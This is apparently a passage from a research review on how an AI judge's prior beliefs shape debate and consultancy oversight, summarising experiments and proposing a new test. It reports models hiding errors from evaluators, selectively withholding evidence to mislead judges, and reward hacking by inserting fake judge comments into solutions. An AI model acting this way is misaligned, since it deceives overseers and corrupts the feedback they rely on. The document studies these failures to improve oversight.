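The formula also shows two things that common test designs can't measure. If half of the claims are true and the judge knows it, the log prior odds are zero and α drops out, so the balanced test sets used in most consultancy experiments can't detect base-rate neglect. And if researchers record only verdicts at a threshold of 50%, they can learn the ratio of α to β but not either weight separately. A judge with both weights at 0.5 gives the same verdicts as a Bayesian at that threshold, but at a threshold of 80% it would accept a claim only if the Bayesian's posterior were at least 94%.

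### People and models with known odds

*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed four experiments that avoid the problem of unknown base rates. A dice throw or similar device picked one of two bingo cages, with odds that the participants knew. Participants then saw balls drawn from that cage. In two experiments, they guessed which cage it was. In the other two, they stated a probability and were paid through a lottery that gave them the most on average if they reported their true belief.

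Mu and colleagues could describe only about half of the people as Bayesians who sometimes make random mistakes. Others gave too much weight to the balls or to the prior. Yet their choices earned 96% of the best possible expected winnings. Mu and colleagues explain that a person with distorted beliefs can still make near-optimal choices when the two mistakes carry equal penalties, but that no distorted belief gives the best choices for every set of penalties. A judge might therefore look well calibrated in a test with equal penalties and then do badly in a job where accepting a flawed program is much worse than rejecting a sound one.

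They also gave the tasks to three generations of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5, from 2022, ignored the prior and was 75% efficient. GPT-4 used Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o, from 2024, was 99% efficient. The questions included the numbers the models needed, so the results are only weak evidence of how a model forms its own prior for a claim about, say, computer code.

No single α fits everyone. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research as finding that people tend to underweight both the prior and the evidence, but that this varies with the person and the situation. A developer therefore has to measure its own judges on the kind of claim they will be judging.

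### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

Experiments on AI oversight have mostly measured starting beliefs more crudely. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* screened 650 people and picked 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Before each session, the judges said whether the claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant for three rounds and answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

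| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before one advisor | After one advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. A single advisor made the mainstream judges less accurate and the skeptics more accurate.

The mainstream judges did worse because they abandoned correct answers more often. In the sessions where a judge's first answer was correct and the consultant argued against it, the mainstream judges kept their answer 39.5% of the time and the skeptics 60.9%. Perhaps people who trust scientific institutions also trust an advisor that cites papers, but the experiment didn't test this. The difference between the groups may be smaller than it looks. Debate's 15-point advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges is statistically significant,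 but its five-point advantage among skeptics is not, nor is the difference in how the two groups responded (p = 0.13).

The judges' starting confidence made a clearer difference. Among judges whose first answer was right, the single consultant persuaded 41% of those with low confidence to abandon it, compared with 36% of those with moderate confidence and 27% of those with high confidence. The theory predicts this, since a judge close to the threshold needs less evidence to cross it. With two debaters, the rates were 12%, 20% and 13%, so low confidence no longer made a judge easier to mislead.

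Judges' general views did not reliably predict their prior on a particular claim. Mainstream judges gave a correct first answer only two to four points more often than skeptics. Grether's formula requires the judge's probability that the claim is true, and the confidence ratings can't be used for this because they aren't probabilities. The researchers classed ratings below 40 as low confidence, but a judge who thought their own answer was less than 50% likely to be right would have picked the other one.

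### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

*Confirmation bias* asked participants for probabilities three times. It gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers. Participants set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer, having been told that its answers were usually but not always correct, and set the slider again. They set it a final time after about 20 minutes of online research, for which half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

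GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, the participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. They would have done at least as well by accepting every answer unread, as a calibrated judge with no other information would.

On average, participants became surer of GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. A high prior cannot explain this. Whatever its prior, a judge who reads evidence correctly may become more confident in one wrong answer, but its log odds cannot rise on average across many wrong answers, because correctly read evidence about false claims points towards "false" on average. Such a rise is therefore a sign of misread evidence, even if the prior is unknown. This experiment's average covers only 12 wrong answers, so misleading search results for a few questions could account for part of the rise.

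In their notes, many participants treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as support for it, which may be how they misread the evidence. That inference is reasonable if their research would probably have exposed a mistake. Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the answer if the research would expose a mistake half the time, but only 1.1 if it would do so one time in ten. The participants were non-experts researching surgery and the law of evidence, and experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research had some value.

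The sliders can also measure a second starting belief, which is how reliable the judge thinks the advisor is. A judge who moves from 50% to 90% after reading the advisor's answer has given it a likelihood ratio of 9. If the advisor is right 75% of the time, whichever answer is correct, the ratio should be 3.

Trusting the advisor can even produce good results that look like skilled oversight. The researchers reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who exchanged none did best. The researchers suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, a strategy that becomes plain deference as the model improves.

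### Counting reversals in both directions

A change in average accuracy can hide how many judges an advisor corrected and how many it misled. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. One statement in each pair was true. After exclusions, 507 people took part across five experiments.

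Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence. They chose again after either reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy.

Of the 92 people who judged debates alone, 41.3% answered the question correctly before the debate and 57.6% answered it correctly afterwards. Debate moved 19 of them (20.65%) from the false statement to the true one and 4 (4.35%) the other way. With one advisor, 16 of 80 people (20.00%) moved to the true statement and 18 (22.50%) moved away from it. Debate did better because it misled a much smaller share of people, while the share it corrected was almost the same.

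Some of the difference is probably because the people who saw debates started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Most of the improvement came from people who held the false general view. They went from 20% right to 44%, so they were still wrong more than half the time. Those with the true view went from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own.

As in the COVID-19 experiment, judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy after consultancy. Confidence rose by 16 points with a single advisor, although accuracy fell slightly, and by 10 points with debate. A developer who asked these judges how helpful the session had been might well have preferred the single advisor to debate.

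### Setting a model's prior by prompt

If the judge is a model, a developer could try to set its starting belief in the prompt. Carro and colleagues did this because the models already knew most of the answers. Without instructions, the five commercial models they tested were right about 84% to 93% of the time. When a prompt gave such models a general view, their specific answers agreed with it 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people answering from their own general views.

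The 87% is an average of 91% for prompts with the true view and 83% for prompts with the false one. The 83% is the better test, because models told to hold the true view would mostly have given the right answers anyway. In three small open models, the prompt alone produced 76% agreement. Adding a demographic persona and adjusting the model's internal activations to match a chosen character raised this to 79%. The adjustment alone produced 58%, and it barely changed the answers of two of the models when the target belief was false.

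Debate did not change prompted beliefs the way it changed human ones. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to hold the false view, fell from 13% correct to 8%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues point out that their prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its false answer may only be following the first instruction. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle the conflicting instructions differently.

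The order of the arguments sometimes mattered more than the assigned belief. The small model Gemma-3-4B, prompted with the true view, was right 72% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 20% when it came second. Asking each question in both orders helps separate a model's prior from a preference for whichever argument comes first.

Telling a model that it believes something sets a direction but no particular probability. A more exact method is to put the updating rule in the prompt. *Using Cognitive Models* gave models evidence from trials at the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and told them to follow Bayes' rule or Grether's formula with chosen weights. Large models changed in the expected direction. When the strongest prosecution evidence came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 56% of cases after the first round under Bayes' rule and in 88% when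 told to overreact to evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did not follow the rules consistently. Training on the formulas cut its average error from 24 to 18 percentage points for weights outside the training range. The order of evidence should not matter under Bayes' rule, but even the large models gave different verdicts when the order changed and they had been told to follow that rule.

Prompts can also change a judge's starting belief unintentionally. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judge that could inspect another system's work directly. The task was to move a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It scored the work at 0.99 when the prompt contained no hint, but scored the same work at 0.70 and failed it when the prompt included a false warning from a supposed expert who had screened the work beforehand. If we read those scores as probabilities,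 one sentence reduced the odds by a factor of about 40, even though the judge had checked the facts. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows why a developer should measure the prior with the exact prompt it plans to use.

### Model judges that reward agreement

Grether's formula treats the prior and the evidence as separate inputs. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, show that a model judge's prior affects how it rates the evidence. They built a set of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims and had 15 models rate how persuasive the arguments were, from 1 to 7. One model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6, although the sentence still offered no evidence. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

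All 15 models favoured the side they agreed with, by up to 3.4 points on average. In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model noted that the argument lacked evidence but still gave it a high score. The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, including one that told the model to judge only the rhetoric, but none removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation.

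The models can be defended on the grounds that they are right about bleach, and that a judge deciding what is true should use what it knows. To answer this defence, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there is nothing to know. They trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him, and its score for the bare claim that he is smart rose from 1 to 6. They trained another copy on 836 critical documents, and its score for the claim that he is a criminal rose from 1 to 7. The models' ratings of the arguments changed along with these beliefs.

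The same thing happened when models judged debates. Zahraei and colleagues gave both sides speeches with the same structure, and the side with the true claim scored up to 2.2 points higher. In OLMo-3-7B, the gap grew from 0.4 to 2.9 points when the instructions asked for explicit reasoning. Most of the models in these tests are small or a few generations old, so it is uncertain how large the gap is in current models.

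A judge like this counts its prior twice, because it also uses the prior to decide how strong the evidence is. In Grether's formula, this would show up as an α above 1, the opposite of base-rate neglect. With α = 1.5, the advisor's acceptance rate in the running example would fall from 60% to 50%, because the judge would underrate evidence for a claim it doubts. But if the judge wrongly believed that most programs were secure, it would also underrate the opponent's evidence of a flaw, which debate relies on to correct the judge.

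### Stated priors and acted-on priors

None of these methods shows whether a judge acts on the belief it reports. The judge with α = 0.304 would report a prior of 30%, because we told it that 30% of programs are secure, but would then rule as if it had started at 44%. If we stopped at step 2, we would conclude that it was perfectly calibrated.

It isn't clear what a language model's report of a belief refers to. Carro and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on what counts as a belief in a model or on how to measure one. Asking a judge for its starting belief may also change its later answer. All three human experiments on AI oversight asked every participant for a first answer, so they can't show whether people who commit to an answer defend it more stubbornly than people who don't.

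The alternative is to ignore what the judge says and watch what it does. We can show it evidence of gradually increasing strength and note the likelihood ratio, L, at which it starts to accept. The advisor's best acceptance rate follows directly:

p + (1 − p)/L

If we know p and the likelihood ratio at which a judge switches its decision, we can predict how much an advisor can gain without knowing what the judge believes. With p = 0.3, the advisor can get the decision it wants 60% of the time from a judge that switches at 7/3, and 84% of the time from one that switches at 1.29.

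To correct the judge, we need to know its prior and its threshold separately. A judge that switches its verdict at a likelihood ratio of 1.29 might have a prior of 44% and a threshold of 50%, or a prior of 30% and a threshold of 36%. Changing the base rate we tell the judge would reveal α, and changing the penalties for its mistakes would reveal β, if it adjusts its threshold to match them. But a judge that always inflates its prior odds by some fixed factor will give the same verdicts as one that always lowers its threshold odds by that factor. To tell these two judges apart, we would have to ask them for probabilities and decide how far to trust the answers.

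## Testing whether models exploit the judge's starting belief

The theory makes three testable predictions about AI models. An advisor that can choose its claim should pick one the judge already finds likely. It should reveal less when the judge's prior favours its claim, and nothing once the prior reaches the threshold. Training on the judge's verdicts should strengthen both tendencies. Experiments support the first prediction when models receive a description of the judge, but experimenters have barely tested the second. Training on verdicts does teach models to mislead, though often with tricks that would work whatever the judge's prior.

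### Choosing the side the judge favours

A judge is easier to convince of a claim it already thinks is likely, so an advisor free to defend either a claim or its opposite should defend whichever one the judge thinks is more likely.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave this choice to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model every question several times with different wording and dropped any question on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. For each remaining question, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, if a model's answer put duty above retribution, the judge was vindictive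 and favoured vigilante justice. They then told the model that its goal was to persuade this judge and asked it to choose a side to defend.

In both consultancy and debate, the models often abandoned their own view when given a description of the judge, but rarely did so without one. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

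The experiment does not show whether switching helps, because the real judge never held the described beliefs. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to stay objective. Its own prior was the same in every condition, and Carro and colleagues did not measure it.

That prior probably affected the results. For a given question, the judge picked the same answer in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates, even though the debaters and their assigned sides changed. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but perhaps the judge shared those beliefs. The four debaters mostly ranked moral principles in the same order, and the judge, a fifth model of the same era, may well have done so too.

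Another of their results suggests the same thing. GPT-5 compared single arguments from the debates without knowing what the models believed, and rated the arguments that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. If the lower-rated arguments won more debates, something other than argument quality was helping to decide the outcomes. Experimenters could check this by asking the judge each question before the debate, then looking only at the questions on which it disagreed with the debater.

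### Revealing less to a favourable judge

Testing the second prediction requires an advisor that knows the truth and a record of what it withholds. Cheng and You had neither, because their senders argued for claims on controversial topics with no settled answer. They did estimate each receiver's prior by sampling its answers repeatedly, and found that gains were generally larger when the prior was medium to high. As a proxy for how much information a sender disclosed, they measured how similar its messages were to one another. Larger models varied their messages more as the rounds went on. But a sender can vary its messages without revealing anything, and Cheng and You compared message similarity across rounds and models, not across receivers with different priors.

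The gains can measure how pliable the receiver is as well as how well the sender chooses its information. The strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 0.23 points on the seven-point scale with one message, and by 1.27 points over three rounds. In theory, a calibrated Bayesian's average belief cannot rise. If the seven positions divide the range of belief evenly, its average position can rise by at most one point, and only because each belief is rounded to one of the seven positions. A gain of 1.27 therefore means that the receiver's average belief rose, either because its priors were too low or because it gave the arguments more credit than they deserved.

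Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to persuade Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the 3B model's average gains before and after training with one of their two methods.

| Receiver | One message, before | One message, after | Three rounds, before | Three rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Training helped, and the skill carried over to a receiver the sender had never encountered. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than training did. The results don't show whether training helped most at the priors where the theory predicts the largest gains.

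*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' play with a known optimum in three textbook games. These included the prosecutor's game with a prior of 30% and a game in which a professor recommends students, a third of whom are strong. The researchers optimised the models' prompts, not their weights. In each round, a model proposed a new prompt for each player that would do well against the other player's current mix of prompts, and a solver then recalculated the mixes. As a stand-in for commitment, the receiver could see the parts of the sender's prompt that shaped its messages.

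After ten rounds, the players could gain only about 0.1 by changing strategy, when the sender earned 1 for an acceptance. The prosecutor's whole gain from misleading the judge is 0.3 in theory. The senders described every strong student as strong and every guilty defendant as guilty, as the optimal policy requires, and misdescribed some of the weak students and innocent defendants.

The models had help reaching this result. The objective included a penalty, taken from the theory, for messages that a rational receiver would not want to follow, and removing it changed the rate of lying considerably. The models had also learned in earlier training to be honest and struggled to hide information, so Li and colleagues added a step that gave the sender feedback on how well it had obscured the truth and let it try again. This step made little difference. Commitment also made little difference, which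 is odd because a prosecutor who can only assert guilt should win no convictions at a prior of 30%. Li and colleagues suggest that the sender's need for a reputation took the place of commitment.

The experiment shows that language models can come close to the optimal policy when the method has much of the theory built in. It doesn't show whether they would find that policy without this help. Because each game used only one prior, it also can't show whether disclosure falls as the prior rises. Repeating the prosecutor's game at a prior of 70%, where the best investigation reveals nothing, would have tested this with little extra work.

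In a longer version, the same receiver played several times and remembered earlier rounds. The sender started out fairly honest, learned that lying worked to its advantage, and then lied less when the receiver retaliated by ignoring it.

### What an evaluator assumes about an empty log

The clearest link between an evaluator's beliefs and what training rewards comes from a simpler setting. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can try to install a component called CUDA normally, in which case any failure leaves an error message. It can also try with error messages switched off, or skip the installation. An empty log could therefore mean that the agent hid a failure or that it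 never tried. The evaluator assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure.

Suppose the evaluator counts a visible failure as a loss of 5, a hidden failure as a loss of 6, and not trying as no loss. If it believes an empty log hides a failure with probability p_hide, it assigns that log an expected loss of 6 × p_hide. Hiding a failure therefore gets a better rating than showing it whenever p_hide is below 5/6, or about 83%. Successful installations look the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

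Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on feedback from simulated evaluators. The agent learned to hide its errors when p_hide was 50% and to leave them visible when it was 90%. When they varied both p_hide and the penalty for hiding, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

In the 90% case, the evaluator's suspicion led the agent to attempt an installation it should have skipped, since the chance of success was only one in ten. Skipping it would have left an empty log, which this evaluator would probably have read as a cover-up. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that an agent sacrifices real performance to avoid looking worse than it is.

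A second example has the opposite kind of log, in which silence normally means success. The agent can install a software package quietly, install it with a long report that the evaluator dislikes, or skip it. When the evaluator was 90% sure that silence meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation. When the evaluator was 10% sure, the agent learned to write the long report. Neither evaluator taught the agent the best action, which was to install the package quietly.

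These simulations are the closest to the test the theory needs, because they set an evaluator's belief, trained an agent and recorded how its behaviour changed. They have two limitations as evidence about language models. The agent had only a few possible actions in a tiny artificial world, and the belief they varied was the evaluator's interpretation of silence, which depends on both its prior and its assumptions about the agent's habits.

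Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and applied Bayes' rule would give feedback that was correct on average, so the agent would not benefit from hiding. As in the one-advisor model, hiding can benefit the agent when the reward instead depends on a yes-or-no verdict.

One remedy is to give the learning algorithm information about what the evaluator believes. This led to the best action in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the feedback fitted several sets of preferences, so the algorithm could not identify the right one.

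Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea using a robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators believed this could treat their approval as approval of grasping, not of hovering. Lang and Forré suggest that AI models could help estimate such beliefs, but their work so far is theoretical. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after evaluators have seen the outcome, when they have less to assume.

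### Training against a judge, with and without an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used much larger models to test the third prediction's general claim, that training on verdicts teaches a model to mislead. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. For the paper, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

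Trained alone against this judge, the model soon began to earn higher rewards with worse answers. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model was also trained as a critic that argued against each solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the model trained alone and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Staying near the peak matters more than raising it by two points, because a developer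 without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

This is strong evidence that training on verdicts can teach a model to mislead a judge and that an opponent helps the judge, but it is weak evidence about priors. A fake comment from the judge would presumably work whatever the judge believed beforehand, while selected evidence works better on a judge already close to its threshold. The researchers varied the judge's strength but did not vary or measure its prior, even though the share of correct solutions rose by several points during training while the judge stayed the same.

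Weakening the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words made it easier to fool. Letting the solver answer the critic then recovered most of the lost accuracy, though this extra turn had made no difference with the stronger judge.

The critic misled the judge too. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing a great deal. An objection raised equally often against right and wrong answers has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not move the judge, but the critic's objections did. A limit of up to 150 words restrained the critic but left it less room to explain a subtle error. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded only for objecting. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend a critic that may lie, arguing that developers would deploy only the solver's first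 answer. They still regard the critic's bold type and capital letters as a weakness, since rules that restrain it may also suppress sound objections.

The judge's prior may have affected one side experiment. The researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. They suspect the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were noisy. A judge with a strong prior would also look stubborn, so measuring its starting belief would help distinguish these explanations.

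### When debate helps a weak judge

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge was good enough to use a critic's help. Elasky and colleagues looked for the point at which a judge becomes too weak to benefit, using debate without any training. Their critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three of five pairings of models on code and logic puzzles, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Those judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

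Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that debate helped in five of eight combinations of task and models. They describe this as a capability floor, although the floor varies by task. The judge gpt-oss-20B gained from debate in mathematics but not in code.

In their mathematics experiments, a single advisor also made judges less accurate. They scored judges on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.64 when it saw only the proposed solution, but 0.54 after the advisor also argued for it. For gpt-oss-20B, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.68. It scored 0.75 with a full debate, the same as with the solution alone, so debate's advantage over consultancy came from avoiding the harm done by one-sided argument.

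The experimenters did not set the judges' priors in any of these tests. On code, Qwen3.5-35B accepted 86% of answers after consultancy and 79% after debate, when about 74% were correct. Julian Michael, an author of the original consultancy experiments, questioned whether debate scored better merely because it made judges agree less often. Elasky and colleagues replied with a measure on which random guessing always scores zero, and the five gains remained. This shows that debate helped those judges tell right answers from wrong ones, but not how much of the agreement after consultancy came from their starting beliefs.

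### The failed training of prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the prover can bet against the estimates it considers wrong. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play both roles on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and training hardly changed the prover. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each of them a probability near 50%.

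Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a basic mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence does not establish this, because the models were small, the debates had few levels, and the model that checked the final subclaims gave inconsistent answers. They also say that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed. The result is better read as a warning that an estimator must be reasonably calibrated before the prover can learn anything from the game.

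### Which experiments varied the prior

The table separates what each group of researchers changed from what they did with the judge's own starting belief.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | The judge's starting belief |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | The description of the judge given to debaters | Not varied or measured |
| Cheng and You | Senders, receivers and claims | Differed between claims; estimated but not set |
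| Li and colleagues (2025) | Games and prompts | One fixed prior in each game |
| Lang and colleagues | The evaluator's interpretation of an empty log | Related belief set directly, in simulation |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | The opponent, the number of turns and the judge's strength | Not varied or measured |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models, tasks and protocols | Not set |
| Guan and Hou | Model size | Not set; the estimator was trained |

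The human studies of judges with opposing views assigned the advisor's side at random and did not train the advisor against either group. None of these experiments trained a language model against judges whose priors the researchers had set, so the predicted gain curve, with its peak where the base rate equals the threshold, remains untested.

### An experiment to trace the gain curve

The running example could become a direct test:

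1. Collect programs whose flaws are already known, along with several genuine scans of each, some of which miss the flaw. Let the advisor see everything and choose which scans to show.
2. Build five sets of programs with base rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Use a simple calculator as the first judge. It takes the true base rate as its prior, works out from the advisor's current behaviour how strong each kind of evidence is, and accepts at 50%.
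4. Train a fresh copy of the advisor on each set, rewarding it only for acceptances. Repeat each run several times, since training results vary.
5. Subtract the acceptance rate of an advisor that must show every scan.

The judge has to recalculate the strength of the evidence in step 3, because an advisor trained against a judge that never reacts would learn to show a clean scan every time.

The calculator would show whether training finds the best policy at all. A language model could then take its place, after the researchers had measured how strong the evidence must be before it accepts. At that stage the theory has a rival. An advisor that relies on tricks such as impersonating the judge might fool it about a fixed share of false claims, whatever the prior. If that share were half, and the judge still accepted every true claim, the two explanations would predict these gains:

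| Base rate | Gain from selecting evidence | Gain from tricks that fool the judge half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | 45 points |
| 30% | 30 points | 35 points |
| 50% | 50 points | 25 points |
| 70% | 30 points | 15 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 5 points |

With 1,000 programs in each set, the margin of error on an acceptance rate is about three percentage points, so the two curves would be easy to tell apart. Repeating the test with an 80% threshold should move the peak to a higher base rate if the advisor is selecting evidence, but leave the order unchanged if it relies on tricks.

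The same runs would test whether advisors reveal less to a favourable judge. With a threshold of 50%, an advisor following the best policy exposes 89% of flawed programs at a base rate of 10%, 57% at 30%, and none at 50% or above. An opponent that can prove every flaw should reduce the gain to zero at all five base rates.

A second set of runs would separate the judge's prior from the true base rate. The base rate would stay at 30% while the calculator's prior varied. The advisor's best acceptance rate should be 38% with a prior of 10%, 60% with a prior of 30%, 87% with a prior of 45%, and 100% with a prior of 60%. The researchers could tell half of the advisors the judge's prior and let the others learn from its verdicts. If the uninformed advisors also learned to hide more flaws from judges with higher priors, they would be exploiting a belief they had inferred from the verdicts.

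## Calibrating the judge

A developer who knows the base rate can work out in advance what correcting the judge's prior is worth. But by the same calculation, a judge whose prior is too low does better than a calibrated one against a strategic advisor with good evidence.

### What a wrong prior lets through

Suppose the advisor shows good evidence, such as a clean scan, for every true claim and for a share m of the false ones. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/m. A judge with prior q and threshold t accepts it as long as

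(q/(1 − q)) × (1/m) ≥ t/(1 − t),

so the largest share of false claims the advisor can pass off is

m = q(1 − t)/((1 − q)t),

capped at 1. The base rate p doesn't appear in this formula, because the judge reasons from what it believes and not from what is true. The base rate only fixes how many true and false claims there are, which makes the total acceptance rate p + (1 − p)m. When q = p, the total is p/t, as before. Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017), in *Resisting Persuasion*, derive the same share for a judge whose prior is correct.

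The table applies the formula to the running example, where p = 0.3 and t = 0.5.

| Judge's prior (q) | False claims that pass | All claims accepted | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 38% | 92% |
| 20% | 25% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| 30% | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 45% | 82% | 87% | 43% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Correcting a judge's over-trust removes what the advisor gains from it, but the advisor still gains the 30 points it would get from a judge who makes no mistakes.

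The direction of the error matters as much as its size. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) reaches a similar result in a model where the receiver misunderstands how two features of the world are connected. The sender gains if this mistake makes the receiver overestimate how often both sides want the same action, while the receiver gains at the sender's expense if it leads to an underestimate.

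Overestimating the prior adds more wrong acceptances than underestimating it by the same amount removes. An audit of 100 programs has a margin of error of about nine points, so it might give the judge a prior of 39% or 21% when the truth is 30%. At 39%, the judge wrongly accepts 45 programs in a hundred, 15 more than a calibrated judge, while at 21% it wrongly accepts 19, or 11 fewer. An audit of 1,000 programs narrows the range of wrong acceptances to between 26 and 34 in a hundred.

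### Correcting the prior

The simplest correction is to tell the judge the base rate for the class of claims it is judging. This may not be enough, since a judge with strong base-rate neglect can be told "30%" and still rule as if it had started at 44%. The developer could compensate by giving that judge a lower number, about 6% if α, the weight on the prior, is 0.304 as before. This fix would be fragile because it depends on an exact estimate of α and on keeping the true figure from the judge.

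It is safer to do the arithmetic outside the judge. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study two people who start from different priors but agree on how likely each piece of evidence is if a given state is true. They prove that one person's posterior can be computed from the other's without knowing what the evidence was. For a single claim, the correction is

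corrected odds = judge's odds × (p/(1 − p)) / (q/(1 − q)).

Suppose a judge that started at 45% sees a clean scan and reports 50%, which is odds of 1. The correction multiplies those odds by (3/7)/(9/11), or 0.52, giving a corrected posterior of 34%. This is correct, because 30 of the 87 programs that this judge accepts are secure. The developer needs to know p and q but doesn't need to see the scan. The correction assumes that the judge reads evidence properly and that only its starting point is wrong.

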